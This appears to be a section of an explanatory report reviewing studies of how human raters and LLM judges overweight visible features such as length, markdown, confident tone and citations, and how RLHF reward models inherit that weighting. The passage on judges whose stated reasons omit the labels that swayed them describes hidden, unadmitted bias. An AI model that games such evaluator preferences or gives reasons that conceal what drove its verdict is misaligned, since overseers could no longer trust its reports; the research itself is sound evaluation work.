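Voters in a study by Miroyan and colleagues favoured longer answers. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which means that a one-unit lead in length on the study's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. For questions that only asked for a fact, the coefficient was 0.156, which raises the chance to 54%. Voters probably favoured longer answers partly because they wanted useful detail, since they rewarded length less when there was less to explain. If they had simply thought that longer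 was better, they would have rewarded length about equally for every kind of question.

Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Readers can see repetition, so they can stop rewarding length once it is obvious padding, but they have no similar visible sign that the extra sentences are false.

Neither study held the content of the answers fixed. Asking people whether an answer is correct, instead of which answer they like, would give better evidence of error. Oliveira and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

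Kabir and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to coding questions over human ones 39% of the time, and that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Hosking and colleagues cite this result and attribute the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because 48% of the answers had no errors, so people could have preferred ChatGPT 39% of the time without ever choosing a wrong answer.

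### Layout

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by their Bradley–Terry scores. In 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of the Arena team, tried to separate the effect of style from the rest. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length was measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly equal.

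GPT-4o-mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings. Length was the main reason for these changes. Headers, bold text and lists had much smaller effects, so these votes are weak evidence that layout alone sways raters.

The adjustment discounts length even when the extra length makes an answer better, so the adjusted ranking is not a ranking by true quality. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a lead of 0.41. If A's answers are one unit longer and length has a coefficient of 0.334, the adjustment reduces the lead to 0.07, or a 52% chance of winning. The reduction is the same whether A pads its answers or explains its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation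 makes the answer both longer and better. In the linked case from the first section, where the correct weight on visible quality was 1.3, this kind of adjustment would treat all of that weight as bias.

Miroyan and colleagues found a weak hint that people may prefer answers with a structured layout. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without. On requests to edit or process a text, people leaned toward the version without search, which often used headings and numbered lists. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.077), and the answers also differed in ways other than layout. Neither team showed people the same text with and without headings, so neither measured style bias in the strict sense.

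### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues varied tone on purpose. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors. Because a change of tone might also change how often the models were wrong, Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the results were:

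| Instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by number of errors in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

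The models wrote new answers for each tone, so the content differed too. For example, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the researchers' own check makes up for much of this by comparing ratings with an estimate of true quality, as the pharmacists would in the medicine case. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that a visible feature misleads raters about a hidden one.

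The estimate of true quality is rough. The researchers knew what they expected to find and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They checked 300 answers spread over five styles, including simple and complex language. If the spread was even, each style had at most about 60 answers, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% is a rise from roughly 6 wrong answers to 14. It is safer to conclude that crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers.

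The crowdworkers may have overweighted tone because they mistakenly took it as a sign of accuracy. If people who sound sure of themselves are usually right, it makes sense to trust a confident answer when there is no time to check it. This rule fails for a model that sounds sure because somebody told it to.

But the crowdworkers also missed faults that they could have found just by reading, such as repetition. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers reported it in 1.2%. For answers written without any instruction on tone, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. The numbers of answers are again small, but the results suggest that confident writing made the crowdworkers read less critically.

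Complex language, another impressive feature, did not have this effect. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly differed between simple and complex answers, although the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones (18.6% against 25.0%).

Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

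Raters also tend to prefer warm answers. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the style adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, using a language model to classify each answer. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These figures come from ordinary votes, so friendlier answers may also have been better in other ways. Tone is also part of an answer's quality when someone wants encouragement or a joke.

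### Citations

Answers with more citations won more votes in the *Search Arena* data, with a coefficient of 0.209. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to match each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited, and to label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

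Since voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, most of them probably did not open the links, or did not mind what they found. That does not show that they gave citations too much weight. A voter who hasn't opened a link can't tell whether the page supports the claim, so she should give every citation the same credit, based on how much citations usually indicate about an answer. To show that this credit was too high, someone would have to check the answers and find that the heavily cited ones were worse than their votes implied. Answers with many cited claims also tend to be longer, so some of the credit for irrelevant citations may be credit for length.

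Voters responded to more than the number of citations. For a given number of citations, voters slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. In one example, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also generally did better, even though they cited fewer sources than similar models.

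Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on the ordinary version of Chatbot Arena, and switched off in-text citations. Across 544 contests, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, though, people significantly preferred the version with search, so searching must have improved those answers in some way that people could notice without seeing a citation. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the answers had more precise dates, names and statistics, though such details can also impress readers when they are wrong.

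Oliveira and colleagues, whose December 2025 study appeared in the first section, found that evaluators gave credit for dense answers and long reference lists whether or not the sources were credible. They sometimes found an answer less credible because its reference list was short. The study is small and mostly qualitative. Three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots to 23 prompts, and two analysts interpreted their scores and comments. A mistake in pasting the citations spoiled the evidence on references in the first round, so that evidence comes mainly from the second, which had only seven prompts and at most 84 evaluations. The evaluators were also inconsistent, and sometimes marked down correct answers with credible sources. The study shows how the preference can arise, but it can't establish how common it is.

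### Would experts do better?

In the tone experiment, Hosking and colleagues found almost five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did in answers written without an instruction on tone. They put "expert" in quotation marks when describing themselves, which is apt because they study language models and the answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Their advantage probably came more from careful checking than from knowledge of the subjects, so a developer might get much of it by giving ordinary annotators more time.

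The three evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues were all academics in communication technology and knew the purpose of the experiment, but they still missed errors. When one prompt asked about a UNESCO charter that did not exist, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected. General academic training seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the subject or checking the claims.

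Miroyan and colleagues asked three expert annotators to judge 100 pairs of answers from their site. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Where they disagreed, the users may have been swayed by surface features, or the experts may have misjudged what the users wanted. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which group judged better, which would require checking which answers were correct.

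### When the instructions run out

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that he feels tired and can't concentrate, and asks why. One annotator may prefer the most accurate answer, another the one that sends him to a doctor, and another the one that calms him down. All of these aims are reasonable, but no answer serves them all best. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use this example in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* to show how much annotators decide for themselves.

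Buyl and colleagues compared annotators' choices in two public safety datasets with a set of explicit principles. They concluded that the annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. But annotators typically get little instruction, so those who choose against a principle may simply never have heard of it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) also points out that annotators who keep choosing helpfulness over a competing principle give helpfulness priority in practice, even if the official principles don't rank it higher.

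An annotator may have to decide what "good" means before she can judge honestly. The supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model has a different kind of discretion, because she knows what good performance is but can misreport it.

Visible features may matter most in these undecided cases. If two answers are otherwise equal, a lead of 0.334 for length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. If the longer answer already has a lead of 2 on other grounds, the same advantage raises its chance only from 88% to 91%. A rater with the same mild preference for length throughout could therefore let it decide many more close calls than clear ones. Neither of the works on discretion tests whether annotators break ties this way.

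### Do raters have a preference to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not reflect a genuine preference. They looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or nearly the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with the same standard greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

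In 44 of the conflicting pairs, the text was identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 57% of these conflicts to people who had no real opinion but gave a rating because the task required one, and another 32% to people who formed a preference from whatever seemed important at that moment. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

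A preference that someone forms on the spot could easily depend on length or layout, since a hurried rater notices these first, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test those features. Their closest evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. It included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and an equivalent request, with different technical wording, at 0. So wording can greatly change a judgement even when the meaning is almost the same. These differences are signs of unstable judgement, but they don't show a general preference for any particular feature.

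Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings on average. Consistency alone does not make their ratings better, because someone who rates nearly every request at 100 will look consistent even if she hasn't thought about them.

Inattention can't easily explain all of these inconsistencies, since they remained among annotators who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues still expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But whether a false answer seems clearly worse depends on whether the rater can tell that it is false.

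### When the preference is a mistake

Many users may want what these raters reward. Headings make a long answer easier to search, and extra detail can save a follow-up question. Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as evidence of what suited the user, without assuming that the winning answer was correct. Hosking and colleagues asked the people who gave overall scores how happy they would be with each answer, so someone who scored a confident answer higher because they would be happier with it was following the instructions.

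Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that if people and LLM judges both value a feature, removing its effect on the judges' scores may move those scores further from human opinion.

This defence does not cover the crowdworkers who looked for factual errors. Their instructions were to look up whether each answer was factually incorrect. If a confident tone led them to miss an error, they were wrong by the standard they were given, even if the answer was pleasant to read.

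The votes for irrelevant citations are harder to classify. A user may like having sources, but presumably because she expects them to support the answer. If she would stop giving credit for a citation after learning that the cited page had nothing to do with the claim, her vote was based on a mistake. Someone who likes headings, by contrast, would probably still like them after learning that they aren't a sign of accuracy.

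Whether a label is wrong therefore depends partly on what the developer wants to learn from it. A user who picks the long answer about the two medicines has truthfully told the developer which answer she prefers, but the developer would be wrong to take her vote as evidence that the medicines are safe to combine.

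## Do AI judges favour visible features more than people do?

Some AI judges seem to reward formatting more than people do, but the evidence doesn't extend to visible features in general. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and human supervisors both gave the visible result about the right weight when they estimated workers' performance from the same figures, and the model was far more consistent. Few researchers have given people and AI judges the same test. Most experiments show only which features change an AI judge's verdict.

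### Rating people with and without data

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. The prompt gave only the names of the executive and the company. On a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", the model gave about 60% of the executives the middle rating and almost none the lowest.

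Nobody knows how many of these executives really were unsatisfactory, so Rilke and Sliwka also tried a scale for which the correct share of each rating is known. They told the model to give a 1 to anyone in the worst fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, a 2 to anyone in the next fifth, and so on, so each rating should go to 20% of them. When the model rated executives one at a time, it put 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next. When it rated five at once, it still put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth.

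Some of this could be sound inference, since a rater who knows little about an executive has good reason to give ratings near the middle. But the model's ratings should still average 3, and they averaged 3.57 for single executives and slightly more for groups. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from its training text, because people tend to write about business leaders in moderate or favourable terms. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

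In their second study, GPT-5-mini wrote applications of about 200 words for three entry-level jobs, at five levels of quality. A separate copy of the model then rated them without knowing the intended level. When it rated applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, it was lenient again, mostly giving the worst applications a 2 or 3 and the next-worst a 3 or 4. Its ratings missed the intended level by 0.75 points on average. Rating five at once reduced the error to about 0.51 points. When it rated in groups of five with the instruction about fifths, it put about 20% of the applications in each category.

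GPT-5-mini can give low marks when an application's weakness is visible in the text. The study doesn't show whether it gives visible features too much weight, because the applications had no real candidates behind them and so no hidden quality to check. The same model also wrote the applications, so it probably treated the same features as signs of weakness when writing and rating them. Human recruiters might have ranked them differently.

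The third study used the typing task from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, where the true performance was known. GPT-5-mini got the same information as the human supervisors: a worker's result on one page out of ten, and the average and spread of all workers' results. When the page result was 10 points higher, the model's rating was about 5.3 points higher and the supervisors' about 5.7. The model's ratings were close to the best possible estimates from the page result.

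The model rated more consistently than the supervisors did. The page result and whether the worker stood to get a bonus together accounted for 99% of the variation in the model's ratings but only 27% of the variation in the supervisors'. The prospect of a bonus made the supervisors lenient but had no effect on the model. On average, the model's ratings were about 9 points closer to the worker's true performance than the supervisors' were when there was no bonus, and about 13 points closer when there was one.

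The wording of the scale still mattered. When the same figures were paired with the labels from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", GPT-5-mini gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating. It could work out how a worker compared with others, but the prompt didn't specify how good a worker had to be to exceed expectations. The typing task shows that an AI judge can weight a noisy number correctly, which is a different skill from ignoring a heading.

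### The same text with and without formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested formatting directly. He used 50 questions, each with two answers that had the same content. One was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. Five LLM judges compared the answers in both orders and could declare a tie, which Soumik considered the right verdict. He measured style bias as

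share of verdicts for the markdown version − share of verdicts for the plain version

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean it chose markdown 88% of the time. Soumik scored length bias the same way, using pairs in which one answer was a wordier version of the other. He also compared the judges with two people on a sample of 30 formatting pairs.

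| Rater | Style bias | Length bias | Chose markdown in the 30-pair sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | not measured | not measured | 57% |

The two people were Soumik and a volunteer. They chose the version they would rather read and use, without knowing which side would have the markdown. One picked markdown 19 times out of 30 and the other 15 times. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce.

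This is the most direct comparison of human and AI taste in formatting here, but it is very small. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 points, which would still leave it below the figures for four of the judges. That margin covers chance variation in the 60 verdicts, but not the possibility that two other readers would have liked bullet points more. However, the small effects of headers, bold text and lists in the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that people's taste for formatting is usually mild.

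The figures may understate the gap. The two people never declared a tie, but Llama 3.3-70B did, choosing markdown for 22 of the 30 pairs and plain prose for only one. The people also saw formatted headings and bullet points, whereas a language model normally receives markdown as text containing asterisks and number signs. Soumik treats the two formats as equivalent. If they are not, the AI judges can't have preferred markdown because it was visually easier to read, though they may have learned from human writing or ratings that readers like it.

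Whether the preference is a mistake depends on what formatting is worth in itself. In the medicine example, a rater who had no time to check how careful the work was could reasonably take a tidy layout as a clue. That reason is much weaker here, because the judge has both texts in full and their content is the same. Formatting may still make a text easier to read, and the results partly fit that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematical questions, where structure may help a reader follow the steps, and zero on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Still, a score of +1.00 means that the judge chose markdown in all 20 comparisons even though it could declare a tie, which is hard to justify when the content is the same.

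The length test paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions averaging 178 words that elaborated but added no new facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama leaned toward the longer version. The scores for Claude and GPT-4o were too close to zero to show a clear preference with only 50 pairs. Soumik also cut 25 good answers to about 40% of their length, removing content, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

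Soumik had no human verdicts on length. In the caption experiment described earlier, the graduate students gave about twice as much credit for extra characters as ChatGPT did, so there is no basis for assuming that AI judges reward length more than people do.

### Judges from 2026

Soumik ran his tests between April and June 2025. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models released since then, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They started with pairs of answers in which one was supposed to be better, changed one thing, and counted how many verdicts changed.

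An LLM judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. One of the newer models, Qwen3.8-27B, did so for about 9% of the prompts in one dataset. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtracted these chance changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

They called the result a bias only if the excess was clearly above 5 verdicts in 100.

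Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. GPT-4o was one of the older two, yet Soumik had found almost no position bias in it or his other judges. The two studies measured position bias differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Soumik showed the judge two identical answers and subtracted one side's wins from the other's. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first in ten pairs and whichever comes second in ten others would score zero on his measure, but swapping the answers would change all 20 verdicts.

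GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalised it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the newer judges switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, even though the prompt had told them to ignore length. Some of those switches may have been right, because the two answers in this dataset were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding can reduce.

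The AI judges also penalised answers for invented citations, whereas human voters in *Search Arena* rewarded even irrelevant citations. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the voters saw links to real pages, while Lukassen and colleagues used fabricated references, some of them implausible. The judges may have reasonably penalised dubious references, or they may penalise all references, which would give a visible feature the wrong weight. Only a test with real citations could distinguish between these explanations.

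Emotional tone still affected the newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Some rewrites changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the wording of each rewrite mattered more than the choice of judge. A fearful explanation of a maths problem may also be a worse one. No people judged the same rewrites, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from tone alone.

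Averaged over all the tests, the excess was 8.6 to 11.3 verdicts in 100 for the newer judges and 8.7 for GPT-4o. Developers seem to have nearly eliminated the effect of order without making judges less sensitive to irrelevant cues overall. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, so their results don't show whether the newest judges still have the strong preference for it that Soumik found.

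How developers turn a model into a judge also affects its bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much to run as the newer LLM judges. All eight were biased by order and tone. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. A note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen's own verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for the two models derived from it.

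Their results also show that a bias can easily look like a strength in a test. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. In both cases, the model was avoiding the answer with the citation. A researcher who added citations only to the worse answers would have concluded that citations made the model more accurate.

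### Do judges mention what influenced them?

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons LLM judges give for their verdicts reveal their biases. They added false labels to pairs of answers, such as saying that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. Six models from 2025 or earlier judged 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a short reason each time.

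The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first answer under the two arrangements of labels. If it chose the first answer 60% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 30% when it had the older one, the shift toward newer answers is 30 points. These are some of the results:

| Label favoured, if the shift is positive | Judge | Task | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
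|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer over older | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Newer over older | GPT-4o | Facts | 30 | 0% |
| Human over AI | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated over uneducated author | Qwen3 235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Newer over older | Qwen3 235B | Facts | 32 | 57% |
| Black over white author | Qwen3 235B | Facts | −3 | 46% |

A shift can be reasonable. An "expert" label is evidence that an answer is accurate if the judge has no reason to doubt the label. GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers shifted by 18 points when the labels were "expert" and "unknown", and by 7 points when they were "human" and "unknown". A recent date is likewise a reason to trust a scientific explanation, but it is a poor reason to prefer a story. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift occurred when it judged stories.

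Marioriyad and colleagues regard the missing explanations as a problem in themselves. The judges were asked for only a concise reason, so brevity may explain why the label was left out. But anyone who relied on those reasons to look for bias would miss most of it. They could also infer influence where there was little, because the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3 235B's reasons on factual questions but hardly affected its choices. Gender labels had little effect on any of the judges, and gender appeared in none of their reasons.

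People also leave out things that influence their ratings. In Bol and Smith's experiment, the sales figure influenced supervisors who had said that sales were no guide to administrative skill. There are no human explanations for the same tasks that the AI judges explained, so it isn't clear whether people or AI judges explain their ratings more faithfully.

### Looking inside the judge

Researchers can also examine an LLM judge's internal calculations to find out what influenced its score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) first measured how seven LLM judges scored answers from 1 to 10 with and without added cues. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had little effect. Even the five kinds that tended to raise scores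 raised them by an average of between 0.02 and 0.24 points.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, gave lower scores to answers that came with a note that 92% of reviewers had found them helpful. A judge that took reviewers' opinions as evidence should have raised its scores, or left them unchanged if it didn't believe the note. The model may have treated the note as an attempt to influence it, but we can't tell from its scores alone. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised did raise its scores, by about 0.8 points on average, while adding a few explanatory phrases raised them by less than 0.2.

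A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. In three small open models, Xu and colleagues compared these numbers for the same answer with and without a cue. Each kind of cue tended to change the numbers in a characteristic way. When they made a similar change to the numbers for an unaltered answer, its score fell as if the cue had been present. When they reversed the change for an answer with the cue, its score returned to nearly normal. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

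The numbers could also help to predict which answers a judge would mark down. Xu and colleagues had kept three sets of questions out of the analysis. When an answer to these questions that the judge marked down was compared with one that it didn't, a simple predictor gave the marked-down answer the higher risk 82% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a language model that had only the text was right 63% of the time. So the calculations contain information about a cue's influence that is hard to get from the text alone.

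This is good evidence that a cue systematically changes scores, at least in small models, but it doesn't establish that the scores were unfair. A note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful is a reason to doubt the answer, and a judge that makes a sound inference from the note would presumably also have some internal trace of doing so. Xu and colleagues also say that their experiment shows one way of changing the score, which may not be the one the model normally uses.

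### How a bounded scale can imitate bias

A ceiling on scores doesn't explain the weak effect of favourable cues. If a judge gives most answers a 9 out of 10, a cue that would add two points can add only one, while a cue that subtracts two has its full effect. A judge that reacted equally to both kinds of cue would then appear to react more strongly to unfavourable ones. Xu and colleagues checked for this by telling the judges to score more strictly, which lowered the average from about 8.5 to about 5.5. Unfavourable cues still had the larger effect.

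The ends of a scale can also make an AI judge look biased about length when it isn't. Suppose that people score some short answers 3 out of 5 and some better, longer ones 5. The judge agrees with them about the quality of every answer but is one point more generous. It gives the short answers 4, but it can't give the long ones more than 5. The gap is two points for the people and one for the judge, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the judge is biased against long answers, or that people favour them too much. If the short answers had been the better ones, the same generosity would have looked like a bias toward length.

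Random error has a similar effect. Suppose a judge scoring answers from 1 to 5 is right half the time, and otherwise equally likely to be one point too high or too low. It can't underrate the worst answers or overrate the best. If it gives a 1 instead of a 0 and a 5 instead of a 6, answers that deserve a 1 will average 1.25 and those that deserve a 5 will average 4.75. The judge will seem too lenient on weak answers and too harsh on strong ones, although it has no such tendency.

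Some of the pattern in Rilke and Sliwka's job applications could come from this. One extra level of intended quality raised GPT-5-mini's rating by only 0.73 points on the ordinary scale, but even the unbiased judge in the example would show a rise of only 0.9. The edge of the scale can't explain why GPT-5-mini gave so many of the next-worst applications a 3 or 4 when it could have given them a 1, so that part of the leniency looks real.

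Asking a judge to choose between two answers avoids the problem of scores reaching the end of a rating scale, but the rate of choosing one kind of answer can also get close to its maximum. A judge that already chooses markdown 97% of the time can hardly show a stronger preference when the formatting gets more elaborate. In either design, an auditor should check whether the ratings or choice rates had room to move in both directions before comparing judges or groups of answers.

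### Self-preference and a taste for style

LLM judges sometimes score text from their own model higher than other text. This self-preference is the closest thing in AI judges to personal favouritism, because the score seems to depend on who produced the text as well as on the text itself. But the judge may be rewarding a style that its model uses, in which case it would give the same credit to anyone who wrote that way, and hiding the author's name would make no difference.

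Gemini 2.5 Flash often chose the markdown version in Soumik's formatting pairs. A preference for its own writing can't explain this, because it wrote both versions of every answer.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting a model's name on a text changed its share of the preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote it. Claude favoured text with its own name on it, while Gemini favoured text falsely attributed to Claude, which is favouritism toward a producer but not self-preference.

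Pagan and colleagues' own experiment used job applications without such labels. Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement. Nine of those models then scored all the letters from 1 to 10, with and without the CV. Every model wrote for the same candidates, so differences in the average scores their letters received were not due to differences between candidates.

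When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the highest-scoring writer's advantage fell to 0.12 points. A sound rater would also rely less on the letter after seeing better evidence about the candidate.

With the CV included, three of the models gave their own letters these scores relative to their usual ones. The second column is worked out from Pagan and colleagues' averages, so it is approximate:

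| Model | Advantage it gave its own letters | Advantage the other eight gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The other evaluators favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters nearly as much as Gemini itself did, so there is little evidence that it prefers its own work. DeepSeek V4 Flash shows a clearer preference for its own letters, but it may be favouring features common in them without recognising that it wrote them.

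Pagan and colleagues tried to explain the scores using measurable features of the text. When they controlled for the job, the substance of the application and each evaluator's general strictness, these features explained the scores almost exactly as well as knowing which model had written the letter (0.910 against 0.911 on their measure, with the CV included). This suggests that evaluators reacted little, if at all, to the writer's identity beyond the measured features.

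Not all of those features are style, however. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they gave the most weight to how closely its meaning matched the job advertisement, nearly three times as much as they gave to readability, the next feature. A letter can match the advertisement because the writer copied its phrases or because the candidate has the right experience, and it is reasonable to reward the second kind of match. When the evaluators also had the CV, they gave as much weight to how closely the letter matched the CV as to how closely it matched the advertisement, which could mean that they checked the letter against the evidence to some extent.

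The model a candidate writes with could still keep them off a shortlist. In the worst pairing Pagan and colleagues found in their simulations, the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About two more of the stronger candidates dropped out of the top half than when everyone used Llama.

The evaluators may have been right to value a good letter, since writing one used to take skill and effort. Pagan and colleagues cite research on a freelance marketplace in which AI writing made applications much less informative, and employers hired the most able workers 19% less often as a result. If any applicant can get a polished letter from a model, polish is weak evidence about the applicant, and a human or AI judge that gives it as much weight as before is overweighting it.

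## What does training on such ratings do to a model?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the chatbot learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. A reward model fitted to ratings that overweight visible features learns to overweight them too. Training the chatbot on those scores can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. This training favours visible quality even when the raters make the best estimates they can.

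### How a reward model learns the raters' weights

A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now A's lead in reward. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. The formula also works backwards, from choices to rewards:

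d = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

In the linked case from the first section, the correct weight on visible quality was 1.3, but one rater used 1.6. When two answers give the same impression of accuracy and one is a unit ahead on visible quality, raters who use the correct weight pick that one 79% of the time, if choices follow the formula, and raters who use 1.6 pick it 83% of the time. A reward model fitted to the second group's labels scores that answer higher by ln(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6, so it reproduces their overweighting in full.

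More labels of the same kind make the developer's estimate of the weight more precise, but they don't correct the error in it. With 100 labels, the margin of error on the 83% is about 7 points, too wide to tell it from 79%. With 10,000 labels, the margin is under 1 point.

Even when each rater weighs the evidence correctly, the pooled labels can give accuracy too little weight. In the unlinked case, each rater scores by v + 0.25s, because her own impression of accuracy is mostly noise. If thousands of raters form independent impressions, the noise averages out and the pooled labels reflect v + 0.25h. A weight of 0.25 is right for one hurried impression but far too low for an average of thousands. The reward model learns this weight from the labels, so it ranks answers as if nobody could judge accuracy well.

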